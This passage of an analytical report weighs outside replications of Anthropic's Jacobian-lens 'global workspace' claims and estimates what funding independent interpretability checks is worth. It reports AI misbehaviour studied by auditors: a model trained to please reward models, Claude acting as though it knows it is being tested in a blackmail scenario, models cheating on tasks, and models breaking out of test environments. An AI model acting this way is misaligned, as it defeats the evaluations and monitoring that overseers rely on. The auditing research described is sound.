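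The developer also compared removing 40 J-space directions from the largest Gemma model with removing 40 random ones. Multi-step reasoning fell by 35.6% without the J-space directions and by 31.8% without the random ones, so the developer concluded that the damage was not selective. That seems slightly too harsh, because routine abilities fell by only 17.4% without the J-space directions, compared with 42.9% without the random ones. Neither interpretation is secure, because the developer used one fixed set of directions, whereas Anthropic chose them separately for each input.

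In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), another group tested the simplest causal claim on a much larger set of 19 open models, with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. In 18 of them, adding a word's J-lens direction halfway through the model made that word the top candidate for at least 92% of the words tested. The exception, Qwen3-8B, reached only 52% at that depth but 98.7% deeper in the model. The J-lens also predicted how each intervention would change the scores of other words, with an average rank correlation of 0.70, against at most 0.04 when the researchers shuffled the words. This is good evidence that the directions have the effects the formula implies, but it doesn't show that models reason with them.

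Viswanath repeated the comparison of concepts injected inside and outside the J-space, using Llama-70B. The model reported the concepts injected inside and denied those injected outside, as Claude mostly did. A natural language autoencoder could still name the concepts injected outside, and they still affected the model's word scores. Viswanath also found that reports became steadily more likely as he enlarged the J-space, with no sharp boundary. These results were announced in forum comments and concern artificial injections, but they suggest that a clean J-lens readout doesn't rule out other influences on a model.

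Neuronpedia hosts many of the public *Jacobian lens* files, which all come from Anthropic's own software library, so a mistake in the library would affect all of them. *JLence* guards against this because its developer wrote the code from a description of the method rather than using the library. The developer also checked the code's results against direct measurements of how small changes spread through each model, and the two agreed to within about 2%.

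### A new finding in Qwen

The J-lens can only show concepts that fit into a single token. Qwen's vocabulary contains many Chinese tokens that each stand for a whole phrase, which led Nanda's team to a pattern Anthropic hadn't reported. On ambiguous text, the J-lens readout often included four tokens with meanings such as "what does it mean" and "this sentence". Nanda calls them interpretative meta-tokens.

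The team first noticed the meta-tokens at the end of a line of verse that reads like prose until the line break. "Song" or "poem" followed shortly after. When the team added text that made the genre clear, the meta-tokens became much rarer and the genre appeared earlier. The meta-tokens also appeared on crossword clues and wordplay, but much less often in Wikipedia articles.

The team tested whether its directions affected Qwen's output by subtracting them while Qwen answered. Given the sentence "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally recognised a pun, but with the directions subtracted it praised the nutritional value of eggs. Across 50 samples for each of six prompts, Qwen recognised the context less often when the directions were subtracted.

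Nanda calls the result preliminary. His team chose the six prompts because the meta-tokens were prominent in them, and increased the intervention's strength until just before the model became incoherent. Simply removing the directions had little effect, as did steering at any single position. A replicator could fix the strength in advance, subtract equally common Chinese phrases as a control, and have someone else choose new prompts. If the result holds, the J-lens can sometimes show which procedure a model is about to run, as well as the concepts it is using.

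The replication also led Blank and others to develop the R-lens, a version of the J-lens that changes how the Jacobian calculation passes backwards through the model. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* reports that the R-lens gives clearer readouts in early layers, where the J-lens is noisy, and picks up some relevant concepts that the J-lens misses.

### What the computing cost

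Nanda's team also fitted a J-lens to Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a model about fifteen times larger than the one in the main replication. Fitting it with four prompts took about an hour on eight H200s (Nvidia AI processors), or about two processor-hours per prompt. The table uses round, illustrative prices of $4 an hour to rent an H200 and $100 an hour for a researcher.

| Prompts | H200-hours | Rental cost | Researcher time for the same money |
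|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | $32 | 19 minutes |
| 25 | 50 | $200 | 2 hours |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | $8,000 | 80 hours |

If one researcher spends two weeks (80 hours) writing test questions and checking results, a lens fitted on 25 prompts adds only 2.5% to the cost. The lens would cost as much as the researcher only if the rental price reached $160 an hour. Using Anthropic's thousand prompts would double the budget for little benefit, because the company found in its own tests that ten prompts worked almost as well.

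These figures probably overstate the cost per prompt, since part of the hour may have been spent loading the model. They also leave out the experiments that follow. Nanda found that a coding agent given the paper could build the lens fairly well, but that it took more care to make sure the evaluations were correct and suitably difficult. He admits that his team didn't check the larger model's lens very thoroughly, so the hour produced a lens that seemed to work rather than a replication.

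### A failed replication on GPT-2

One self-described beginner got a very different result. This researcher tested GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million) on 60 new prompts, measuring how highly each lens ranked the model's own next word. The J-lens beat the logit lens at none of the 11 layers tested in the small model and at one of 23 in the medium model. Even that win is doubtful, because the reported ranks of 221 for the J-lens and 220 for the logit lens would make it a narrow loss (a lower rank is better).

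The code was probably sound. With the identity matrix in place of *J*, it reproduced the logit lens exactly, and its Jacobian agreed very closely with direct measurements. The small sample doesn't explain the result either. The researcher first fitted *J* on 30 sequences, more than Nanda used, and got a similar result with 150.

The main problem is that the measure scores a lens on how well it predicts the next word. Anthropic claims that the J-lens finds concepts the model is using but hasn't said, not that it is better at predicting the next word. On the question about the animal that spins webs, a lens that shows "spider" scores worse than one that shows "eight", because "eight" is the correct next word. The logit lens has an advantage because it shows what the model would say next.

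The researcher also tested how well each lens predicted the next five words, and the J-lens again did worse. This test is fairer because the J-lens includes effects on later positions, so the result deserves some weight. But a lens still scores higher for predicting words that appear later in the text, whereas an auditor would mostly want the J-lens for finding concepts that never appear there.

GPT-2 is also a poor choice for this comparison, because the logit lens works unusually well on it. In *JLence*, the logit lens tied with or beat the J-lens in the middle layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but the J-lens led in a related 7-billion-parameter model. At layer 19 of the larger model, the J-lens matched the model's next word 10.7% of the time, against 2.7% for the logit lens. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, because the tutorial's model had only 0.8 billion parameters and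 the J-lens still beat the logit lens on a measure of how early the relevant concepts become readable.

A separate engineering test on GPT-2 medium suggests that the fitted matrix may also need adjusting. The J-lens again did worse than the logit lens, apparently because *J* gave too much weight to grammar and punctuation. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to *J*, which mixes in some of the logit lens, improved the results at every layer. At layer 12, the adjusted lens scored 0.294, compared with 0.275 for the logit lens.

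The failure on GPT-2 therefore shows that the J-lens isn't better than the logit lens on every model and task, which limits the methodological claim. But the comparison has almost no bearing on whether Claude has a cognitive space, because it didn't test for intermediate concepts.

The beginner's experiment did reveal a problem that affects other lens comparisons. Both lenses add the same fixed term to their scores, and in GPT-2 this term has a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of token frequency. A lens can therefore rank the right word highly just by favouring common words. When the beginner kept only the largest 1% of the entries in *J*, the J-lens appeared to beat the other lens at 7 of 11 layers, but it produced only nine different top words across all 60 prompts, all filler such as commas and spaces. Subtracting the fixed term greatly changed both lenses' ranks but didn't change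 which lens did better. Anyone comparing lenses could include a fake lens that always gives the most common words, and discount any score that the fake lens can match.

### Whether the lens helps auditors

Outsiders have done the least testing on the practical claim, which matters most for safety. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own case studies. In one, Claude received fabricated search results and the J-lens showed words such as "fake" and "injection", although Claude's output didn't necessarily mention them. Nanda was very impressed, because he hadn't thought of that explanation when he first read the example. He was also impressed that the J-lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to please reward models, whose flaw had taken many researchers a long time to diagnose. But he is unsure how far this success would carry over from planted flaws to natural ones.

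Another case study is about Claude recognising that it is being tested. In a scenario where Claude could commit blackmail, the J-lens showed words such as "fictional". When Anthropic's researchers removed these representations, Claude sometimes behaved worse. They concluded that awareness of the test had been hiding a harmful tendency. Nanda suggests a more mundane explanation. The intervention may stop Claude from writing such words, and a model that can't write "this looks like a test" may reason differently from then on. He still expects a real effect, because without the intervention Claude didn't commit blackmail even in the runs where it never mentioned a test.

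A checker could distinguish between the two explanations by leaving the activations alone and banning the same words from Claude's output. If blackmail rises just as much, the intervention isn't evidence of hidden awareness. The same control would be useful for the steering vectors in Anthropic's risk report.

Anthropic also gave the J-lens to an auditing agent. The J-lens did moderately better than SAEs and about as well as natural language autoencoders in some settings, but much worse on models that switch languages or cheat on their tasks. Some of the answers the researchers treated as correct came from natural language autoencoders, and Nanda isn't sure those answers were right.

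He expects the J-lens to be useful for generating hypotheses but to produce many false alarms, and he would like data on how many. He also expects its errors to matter more when researchers intervene than when they only read. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of the open model Minerva-7B, reached a similar conclusion. The J-lens detected slightly more of the words that the model was suppressing than the logit lens did (for example, 25 against 21 in the later middle layers), but the study found it more useful for reading than for intervening. This evidence doesn't include a false-alarm rate. An auditor could measure one by running the J-lens on a few hundred ordinary conversations and counting how often it shows words like "secretly" or "trick" for no good reason.

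### Whether it is a workspace

More experiments could settle all the disagreements described so far. Researchers could write harder questions for Qwen, repeat the selectivity test on a larger open model, or count false alarms. Experiments mostly wouldn't settle the dispute over the word "workspace", because the critics largely accept Anthropic's measurements and disagree about what to call them.

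Erik Hoel, who works on theories of consciousness, makes the sharpest objection in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*. The J-lens measures how strongly a small change inside the model affects its output, so in his view it measures little more than how reportable something is. Neuroscientists' versions of the workspace also require separate modules and activity that loops back on itself, which language models lack. He argues that Anthropic dropped these requirements and kept those that naturally accompany reportability. He can then explain each result more simply. For example, what Anthropic calls broadcasting may just mean that later layers are more likely to use highly reportable information.

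Hoel is right that the evidence from verbal report is partly built into the method, but his argument is weaker against the reasoning experiments. He asks how reportability could fail to involve internal reasoning, but a concept could easily affect what a model says later without being used in its reasoning. For example, exchanging "spider" for "ant" might not have changed the number of legs the model gave. The Spanish experiment is also hard to explain as reportability alone, because Claude still wrote in Spanish after the exchange. *JLence* failed to find that selectivity in smaller models, so Hoel's reading is more plausible for them than for Claude.

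The neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory were much more favourable. Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They also list differences from the brain, including the lack of ongoing activity when nobody is prompting the model. They are unsure whether concepts enter the J-space suddenly, as information seems to enter human awareness, or gradually. They also think 25 concepts at once is a lot, since human working memory holds about three or four items.

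Their comments changed the paper. Anthropic ran further experiments while they were writing, and found that ambiguous evidence stays ambiguous in early layers but quickly becomes all-or-nothing in the J-space. It also found that the 25 tokens amount to only about six coherent ideas. This is a real benefit of inviting critics before publication, though it makes them less independent, and these two critics have an obvious interest in the success of their own theory. (Dehaene also discloses that Claude Opus 4.8 helped with the first draft of the commentary.)

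Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study AI consciousness, offer the most useful way to divide the dispute, into three increasingly strong claims. The first is that a model has some representations it can report and reason with. The second is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what effects it has. The third is that the stream serves a set of separate modules, as the original theory requires. They find strong evidence that the representations exist, some signs of a unified stream, and little evidence of modules, which Anthropic itself says it has not shown.

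They also point out that J-lens directions might be unusually influential just because the J-lens is designed to find influential directions. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) lend this some support in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, which shows mathematically that the J-lens favours directions in which a small change grows strongly and coherently as it passes through the network. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues say that this explains earlier J-lens results, but they are agnostic on whether such directions have anything to do with a workspace.

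Experiments could still narrow the disagreement. Butlin and his co-authors would be more convinced of a unified stream if researchers found attention heads that carry most of the J-space's contents accurately, because Anthropic's results so far are averages that could hide large gaps. Dehaene and Naccache suggest showing a model an image at gradually increasing contrast and checking whether its J-space representation switches on abruptly, which would strengthen the analogy with the brain. Hoel could accept that result and still say that a system without modules or feedback loops has no global workspace, because he uses the older definition.

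## Estimating whether a grant would add anything

Nanda, Blank and Bhatia replicated part of Anthropic's global workspace paper almost as soon as it appeared, so a grant for a second basic test on the same Qwen model would have added very little. A grant to test the steering vectors in Anthropic's February risk report might also add little, because Anthropic could refuse access or release its next model before the results came in. A funder has to estimate how likely such outcomes are before anyone runs an experiment.

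### A formula for the value of a check

Roughly, the value of a check is

*V* = *w* × *d* × *c* × *S* × *n*

where

- *w* is the chance that the claim is wrong or overstated,
- *d* is the chance that the check shows this, if it is so,
- *c* is the chance that someone then changes a decision,
- *S* is the stakes, meaning how much better the new decision is than the old one, in dollars,
- *n* is the chance that nobody else would have done the check in time.

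The grant is worth making if *V* is well above the grant's cost. The stakes, *S*, are easy to overestimate. If a company spends $10 million on a monitor and a check leads it to buy a slightly better one, *S* is the value of the improvement, not the $10 million.

A funder should estimate each chance assuming that the earlier conditions hold. This matters most for *n*, because the claims with the highest stakes also attract the most critics. A commenter on *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, a plan for a team to replicate AI safety papers, suggested that any finding gets critical scrutiny once enough depends on it. The plan's author replied that waiting that long is bad practice. Both could be right, in which case the best targets are claims that already influence decisions but aren't yet famous.

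If someone else would do the same check six months later, the grant only gets the result six months sooner. That is worth a lot if a company makes a release decision in that time, and very little if nothing happens.

Informed people disagree about *w*. Zephaniah Roe, then posting on LessWrong as zroe1, reported trouble replicating several well-received AI safety papers and called one of them "mostly false", but declined to name it. One commenter agreed that many such papers don't replicate well, and added that Anthropic's interpretability team often over-hypes its research. *Principles*, however, predicts that most replications will confirm the original paper and find at most two tiny problems. These views are easier to reconcile if false claims are rare and overstated ones common. That would fit the finding by Joshi and colleagues that about half of the claims they sampled were worded more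 strongly than the method supported. In the formula, an overstatement should count only if it is large enough to mislead whoever makes the decision.

The formula also leaves out the benefit of confirming a sound claim. If *a* is the chance that a pass persuades someone to rely on the claim who otherwise wouldn't, and *G* is the gain when they do, a rough extra term is

(1 − *w*) × *a* × *G* × *n*

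A careless check can also appear to refute a true claim, and a funder should subtract the expected harm from the grant's estimated value. *Principles* concedes that a failed replication is as doubtful as the paper it tests, and proposes asking the original researchers for help before publishing a failed replication.

*Principles* proposes choosing papers by five criteria that nearly match this formula. A paper's vulnerability corresponds to *w*. Its influence on policy and company practice, and the amount of other research that depends on it, affect *c* and *S*. The other two are the difficulty of replication, which affects cost, and how recent the paper is. A commenter pointed out that no criterion corresponds to *n*, even though a company may already have replicated the result or have a strong incentive to.

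### Two worked examples

The inputs below are all invented. In the first example, a company has published a famous tool for reading activations, and a researcher tests on an open model whether it beats an older tool. In the second, a company is relying on steering vectors to justify a release, and a team tests whether those vectors stop the company's new model from believing it is being tested.

| | Cheap test of a famous method | Slow test behind a release |
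|---|---|---|
| Chance the claim is wrong or overstated (*w*) | 50% | 20% |
| Chance the check shows it (*d*) | 80% | 50% |
| Chance a decision changes (*c*) | 10% | 5% |
| Stakes (*S*) | $2 million | $100 million |
| Chance nobody else would do it in time (*n*) | 20% | 80% |
| Value | $16,000 | $400,000 |
| Cost | $8,200 | $384,000 |
| Value per dollar spent | $1.95 | $1.04 |

The cheap test costs two weeks of a researcher's time at $100 an hour, plus $200 for computing. The slow test puts a team inside the company. A realistic size is six people for four months, which is what Apollo Research is sending into OpenAI, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. At the same hourly rate and 160 hours a month each, the team would cost $384,000.

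The estimate is too uncertain to show that the cheap test is twice as good. If a funder is typically off by a factor of two on each of the five inputs, in either direction and independently, the product is typically off by a factor of almost five. The calculation is more useful for finding which input, if wrong, would reverse the answer.

For the cheap test, that input is *n*, the chance that nobody else would do it. The test isn't worth its cost if *n* is below about 10%, and a funder can learn a lot about *n* by emailing the five groups most likely to be working on the test already.

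For the slow test it is *c*. If the company agrees beforehand to delay the release should the check fail, and this raises the chance of a changed decision from 5% to 50%, the value rises to $4 million. If the company won't wait and the chance drops to 1%, the value is $80,000, about a fifth of the cost. A check that misses one release may still be in time for the next, provided the company still uses the same method. Anthropic, for example, has kept citing interpretability evidence for later models.

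The second example also has an 80% chance that the claim is sound. Suppose that, if it is, the check has an 8% chance of leading another developer to adopt the method, for a gain of $1 million. The extra term is then 0.8 × 0.08 × $1 million × 0.8, or about $51,000. That strengthens the case for the grant but wouldn't justify it alone.

### Who has checked so far, and who paid

The next table covers eleven well-documented checks of companies' interpretability claims, including some that company staff carried out or joined. "Unclear" means the public record doesn't establish who paid for the work.

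| Claim | Checkers | Who paid | When the check appeared | Documented company response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's neuron labels, 2023 | Huang and colleagues | Open Philanthropy, in part | Same year | None found |
| Good label scores for SAE features, 2023 | Heap and colleagues, later Korznikov and colleagues | Unclear | At least 14 months later | None found |
| SAEs as a way to find a model's own units, 2023 | Paulo and Belrose at EleutherAI | Unclear | At least 14 months later | Google DeepMind's team told the checkers how it had set its random seeds |
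| SAE features for detecting concepts, 2024 | Google DeepMind's own team; Kantamneni and colleagues, including two DeepMind researchers | Google DeepMind, in part | Following year | DeepMind published its negative result and cut back basic SAE research |
| SAE features for steering, 2024 | Wu and colleagues, in AxBench | Unclear | Following year | None found |
| Attribution graphs, March 2025 | EleutherAI, Goodfire, Decode, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Anthropic, in part | About four months later | Anthropic backed a public software library and co-wrote the joint review |
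| Claude's two-step recall of capitals, March 2025 | Arora and colleagues at Transluce and Stanford | Unclear | At least nine months later | None found |
| Interpretability tools in audits, 2025 | Sheshadri and colleagues, in AuditBench, mostly Anthropic staff and fellows | Anthropic, in part | Following year | Anthropic published the finding that the tools help mainly on easier targets |
| Introspection in Claude, 2025 | Vogel, later Lederman and Mahowald | Unclear | Same year for Vogel, 2026 for the others | None found |
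| The global workspace, July 2026 | Nanda, Blank and Bhatia | Unclear for the project; Google DeepMind employs Nanda, who mentors the others through MATS | Almost at once | Anthropic supplied a draft and published Nanda's review |
| The global workspace, July 2026 | The developer of JLence | Unclear | Within five months | None found |

Only the first check has a documented philanthropic funder, and the funder's grant may have been for broader research. It is unclear who paid for seven of the eleven checks, partly because nonprofits often pay for such work out of general support. Miller, for example, was at FAR.AI when he retested the GPT-2 naming circuit in 2024. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among FAR.AI's main supporters in 2025, but doesn't show who paid for his study the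 year before.

The record includes almost no grants aimed at a particular check, so a funder can't use it to judge whether such grants work well. It does suggest that checks get done faster when the company cooperates. The two fastest group efforts, on attribution graphs and the global workspace, both had Anthropic's help. The basic controls on SAE features took more than a year, although anyone with an open model could have run them. Companies responded only where their own staff took part in the check or were in contact with the checkers.

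None of the eleven checks led to a documented change to a release, a monitor or a risk assessment. The clearest change of any kind was DeepMind's decision to cut back SAE research, which was due in large part to the team's own experiment. This is some evidence, though not strong, that *c* is low. If 24% of checks led to a safety decision, eleven checks would still produce none about 5% of the time, and most of these checks were not aimed at such a decision.

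A funder can't estimate *n* from the table either, because it lists only checks that someone did. The funder could instead sample 50 company claims from a fixed period and count how many received an outside test within six months, doing this separately for claims about open models and claims about the company's own models. This would take a few days and be more informative than most of the guesses in the formula.

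### Who would check anyway

Academics have a good reason to test a famous method, since a surprising failure is publishable. They have less reason to rerun an obscure result from one company's risk report, especially if it will probably hold. *Principles* argues that neither peer review nor online debate fills this gap, because outsiders rarely engage deeply enough with a paper and its authors can't be expected to correct every flaw across years of work.

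Rival companies have the skills and computing power to check interpretability claims. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and OpenAI accepted that Anthropic's tests had found areas for improvement, such as sycophancy and cooperation with misuse. But those tests covered only behaviour. Anthropic is unlikely to give a rival access to Claude's activations, so Nanda's team had to use Qwen.

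Government institutes are better placed to ask for confidential access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes voluntary agreements with the American and British institutes for AI standards and security. But Founders Pledge, which advises donors and makes grants, argues that these bodies and the EU AI Office have to rely on outside experts even to fulfil their basic mandates. Governments may therefore need nonprofits to carry out their checks. Some nonprofits sell this service. *AI Action Plan RFI* says that Transluce contracts with companies and governments to audit frontier systems.

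Hobbyists are quick and cost a funder nothing, but the quality of their work varies widely, as it did with the Jacobian lens. A small grant for a second reader to check their work might add more than a grant for another experiment.

AI systems may soon do the simplest checks for almost nothing. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) presents a large set of replication tasks with automatically generated grading criteria that can be used to train such systems. If systems trained this way become reliable, *n* will fall sharply for any claim that comes with public code and an open model. They won't help with claims about activations that only the company can read.

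Companies also check their own work. A commenter on *Principles* points out that companies presumably test a safety technique before adopting it, which amounts to a replication. The author doubts that this happens much and replies that outsiders wouldn't see the results anyway. DeepMind and Anthropic have both published unfavorable results about their own tools, so the doubt seems somewhat too strong.

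ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, under a November 2026 agreement, Goodfire's researchers will analyse OpenAI's models during training, while Apollo Research, METR and Transluce assess alignment and monitoring. Goodfire's work could be the first sustained interpretability research by outsiders within OpenAI. However, it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks it looks a lot like contract work. It probably lowers *n* more for debugging OpenAI's models than for publicly testing OpenAI's claims.

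An article in Fortune (2026) argues that the FRONTIER Act, a bill under which outside experts would evaluate companies' safety frameworks, would create a market for independent verification. If so, philanthropy would matter mainly in the years before that market exists. Interpretability might still get little attention, because current evaluations focus on other things. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), for example, describes such evaluations as evidence about models' capabilities and safety mitigations.

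*n* looks low for famous methods on open models and fairly high for claims about the internals of one company's model. Unfortunately, the neglected claims are also the hardest for outsiders to test.

### The money available in 2026

Philanthropic funding for AI safety has grown so quickly that a shortage of money is a poor explanation for missing checks.

| Source or recipient | Amount | What it covers | Status |
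|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | About $1 billion | All AI grants in 2026 | Estimate |
| Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team | Over $150 million | Grants in 2025 | Reported total |
| OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion | All programmes, in the year from March 2026 | Pledge |
| OpenAI Foundation | Over $130 million | Its AI resilience programme | Grants close to final when announced |
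| Schmidt Sciences | $300,000 to $1 million per project | New interpretability methods against deception | Open call, closed in May |
| Resolution | $160 million | Alignment theory and rigorous experiments | $108 million firm, $52 million conditional |
| zroe1's proposed replication team | About $200,000 a year | Most important AI safety papers | Proposer's estimate |

These amounts overlap, so adding them would count some money twice. The 2025 figure for technical grants comes from *Coefficient Giving*, MATS's description of a fellowship with that team. It is unclear how much of any total goes to interpretability or to checking claims about it.

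The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, gave away only $7.6 million in 2024, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Its new budget also covers medicine, jobs and community groups. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) lists "supporting independent testing and evaluations" as part of the foundation's work on model safety. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* gives the $130 million figure, which also covers work on biosecurity, cybersecurity and young people.

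The OpenAI Foundation's remit is wide enough to cover interpretability checks, though it has an obvious interest in OpenAI. Its advertisement for the programme's founding grantmaker, *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, includes interpretability research in model safety. The job pays $220,000 to $300,000 a year, more than the entire annual budget zroe1 proposed for a replication team.

If a grantmaker is paid $260,000 a year for 2,000 hours of work and spends 40 of those hours assessing the $8,200 test in the first example, the assessment adds about $5,200 to the cost. A funder can avoid most of this extra cost by paying for small checks in batches.

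Schmidt Sciences is the funder closest to the subject, but *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*, an AI-written listing, describes its call as a pilot programme for new methods of detecting and reducing deception. An applicant might include a stress test of an existing method as a baseline, but someone who wanted only to run the stress test would struggle to fit that description or spend the minimum of $300,000.

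The firm part of the grant to Resolution, a research organisation formerly called Sequent, would alone pay for zroe1's team for 540 years, which shows how large the alternatives are. But zroe1's estimate is probably too low for this kind of work. It assumes that a junior researcher can establish how solid a paper is in 10 to 25 hours, so at $100 an hour the team could check 80 to 200 papers a year. A search for backup components in a circuit, or an audit with 14 planted flaws, would take far longer. *Principles* also notes that computing alone can cost thousands of dollars for a minimal replication.

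A budget ten times as large would still be only 0.2% of what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI. People who can do the work are probably scarcer than money. Anyone who can find the flaw in a circuit explanation could also get a job developing new methods, and Resolution says it pays well above the norm for nonprofits and universities. A replication team of mostly students would cost less, but companies could more easily dismiss its negative results.

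### Is checking the best use of the money?

Nobody appears to have argued in print that checking companies' interpretability claims is the best thing philanthropy can still do for interpretability, but one can build the case from narrower arguments. *Principles* claims that researchers have too little incentive to replicate each other's work, although it covers AI safety papers in general. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, argues that the most important findings about frontier AI are the hardest to verify because the evidence stays inside the companies. His examples are models that broke out of their test environments. Founders Pledge says that donors can pay for the expertise that regulators lack, and Zaremba wants independent institutions to evaluate model safety.

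None of these arguments compares interpretability checks with other uses of the same money, so they don't directly support the word "best". The weaker claim that such checks are underprovided has better support. A commenter on *Principles* asked for an example of an important safety paper that went unquestioned for too long, where an early replication would have saved effort overall. The author named a paper on adversarial training by Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. That is a weak example, because the paper's own authors later admitted that parts of the original write-up were misleading.

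SAEs are a better example. If someone had compared them with untrained networks and plain probes a year earlier, DeepMind might have changed direction sooner, given how readily it did so later. But researchers in 2024 might also have blamed the small models or the quality of the SAEs and carried on.

#### New methods and theory

Resolution justifies its grant by arguing that AI systems can now make real progress on alignment theory, and that theory offers more sources of ground truth than chasing scores in experiments. Schmidt Sciences also spends its interpretability money on new methods. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford essay, responds to doubts about the field by calling for "truly transformative" theories and for work on important problems instead of toy examples.

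Showing that a company's monitor doesn't work doesn't give the company one that does, so a funder who cares about safety eventually needs someone to build one. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that OpenAI supports outside research for a related reason. The company wants some of this research to be useful even if today's main methods don't scale. The $7.5 million went to a British government fund worth more than £27 million in total.

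But checks can also contribute to new methods. The R-lens came out of the replication of the Jacobian lens, and Paulo and Belrose's comparison of seeds gave SAE designers a new property to measure. A new method will also need its own check if a company wants to rely on it. The argument for funding theory is strongest when the alternative is another test of a method that everyone already doubts. It is much weaker when the alternative is testing a method that a company uses now, since Resolution's theory may take years to replace it.

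Governments might also pay for the new methods. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* argues that the United States should speed up interpretability research to keep its technological lead. A government has less reason to pay for tests that could embarrass its own country's companies, which is an argument for philanthropy to fund them.

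#### Access as the limit

Holz complains about access, and former OpenAI researchers have made the same complaint more bluntly. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers the company recently fired, describes outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, even though chief executive Sam Altman had publicly promised them access like an employee's. thezvi agrees that the November agreements fall short of that promise. They are short pilots that exclude access to the company's internal chat and limit whom the assessors may talk to.

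The agreements still allow far more than outsiders had before. METR (2026) says it had API access to GPT-5.6 Sol and its raw reasoning for its June evaluation, and that OpenAI had to approve the published post. Such access isn't enough to test a feature or a steering vector. *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* (UA.News) reports that Apollo will be able to query unfinished versions of models and see training data. The access covers only agreed claims, models and periods.

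In the formula, lack of access pushes *d* towards zero, however large the grant. This is a decisive reason not to fund experiments on Claude or GPT before the company has agreed to them. It doesn't apply to tests on open models, and the delay in testing SAEs shows that even those tests don't happen promptly on their own.

Verifiers who get access from companies also need money for salaries. According to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies have provided access and tokens, so its staff's pay has to come from elsewhere. If companies grant more access, demand for independent funding will probably rise.

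#### Interpretability as a poor bet

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that trying to explain AI systems through their internal mechanisms is misguided. They think the systems are too complex to explain this way and that years of effort have produced little of use. DeepMind's change of priorities somewhat supports their view, though its team hasn't abandoned interpretability.

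Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagrees and sees a real possibility that interpretability will succeed before models become overwhelmingly powerful. He has an obvious stake in that view, and the evidence on circuits and audits shows that much work remains. But the value of an independent check depends on what companies already use interpretability for, not on whether he or Hendrycks is right about what it will achieve.

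A sceptic who thinks that steering vectors rarely do what researchers say should expect *w* to be high, and so has more reason to want the ones in Anthropic's risk report tested. A stronger sceptical objection is that *c* is low, because Anthropic also relies on behavioural evidence and would probably release the model anyway. One could therefore oppose every grant for new interpretability methods and still support a few checks, as long as companies cite interpretability when they decide what to release. If they stopped citing it, those checks would lose most of their value.

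## Designing and paying for independent checks

A funder who wants a claim tested could employ a small team for a year, make small grants quickly, offer a prize, pay for a study whose design reviewers approve before there are any results, or pay a critic and the original researchers to run a test that both accept. Researchers in other sciences have tried several of these options, and how much they spent and completed is a useful guide to what a funder should expect.

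### Precedents in other sciences

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation helped pay for large replication projects in psychology and cancer biology. The psychology project began in 2011, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Psychology's Largest Replication Effort Reveals Low Rates of Reproducibility*. The project's paper, *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), reports that 97% of the 100 original studies had statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. The replications' effects were on average half as large as the originals'.

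Other measures gave different success rates. The replicators judged that 39% of the effects had replicated, and 47% of the original effect sizes fell within the replication's margin of error. When they pooled the original and new data and assumed the original data were unbiased, 68% of the effects were statistically significant. A critic could therefore quote 36% and a defender 68% from the same experiments, so a grant agreement should specify the measure of success before anyone has results.

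*Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* describes an attempt by Errington, Denis and colleagues to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers. They finished only 50, from 23 papers. The process took 197 weeks on average. The team budgeted $25,000 per paper but spent $52,574 on each of the 29 papers that reached the laboratory, about $1.5 million in all. That is roughly $30,500 per finished experiment, excluding the cost of running the project.

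Missing information and materials caused much of the delay. None of the 193 experiments was described in enough detail for the team to repeat it without asking questions. The original authors shared no data for 68% of the experiments, and for 32% they were no help or didn't reply. One group agreed to share a plasmid (a small ring of DNA), but after more than a year of legal paperwork the team gave up and made its own.

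Effects in the finished experiments were 85% smaller on average than in the originals, according to BioSpace's *Study Calls Out Lack of Reproducibility in Cancer Research*. 46% of the effects passed more of the project's criteria than they failed, according to Cambridge MedChem Consulting's *Reproducibility Project*. But we can't assume that the 143 unfinished experiments would have given similar results.

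The Institute for Replication, which organises checks of economics and political science papers, avoided most of these delays by choosing journals that make authors share their data and code. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, 2026) covers the first 110 papers the institute checked. Teams could reproduce more than 85% of the published claims. When they made other reasonable choices in the analysis, 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant and kept their direction. Teams spent an average of 13 working days on each paper.

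The institute's figures probably make the two fields look better than they are because the sample over-represents papers with public data, as its researchers acknowledge. In *Half the Building Is Still Standing*, Saunders compares the 85% with 53.6% in another project. That project's papers date from 2009 to 2018, before many journals had strict sharing rules.

The teams also found coding errors in about a quarter of the papers. A paper with a coding error can still reproduce perfectly, because the rerun repeats the error. A funder who pays only for reruns would miss many of these errors.

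### What is different about interpretability

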